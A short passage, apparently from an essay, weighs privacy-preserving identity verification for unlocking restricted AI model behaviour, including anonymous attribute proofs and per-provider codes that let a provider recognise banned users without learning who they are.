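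Defenders of verification can reply that the provider needs only one fact about the user, such as "over 18" or "licensed nurse". A licensing body or identity service could confirm this without passing on the person's name, and anyone who objected could keep using the ordinary model. This is a good answer when the ordinary model is useful and the restricted behavior could seriously harm others. It is much weaker if the provider withholds so much that ordinary use requires identification.

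Anonymous proof also makes penalties harder to enforce, since a banned user could return with a new certificate. The identity service could prevent this by giving each person a single code for each provider. The provider could then recognize a returning user without learning who they are, but people would have to trust the service not to reveal which codes are theirs.
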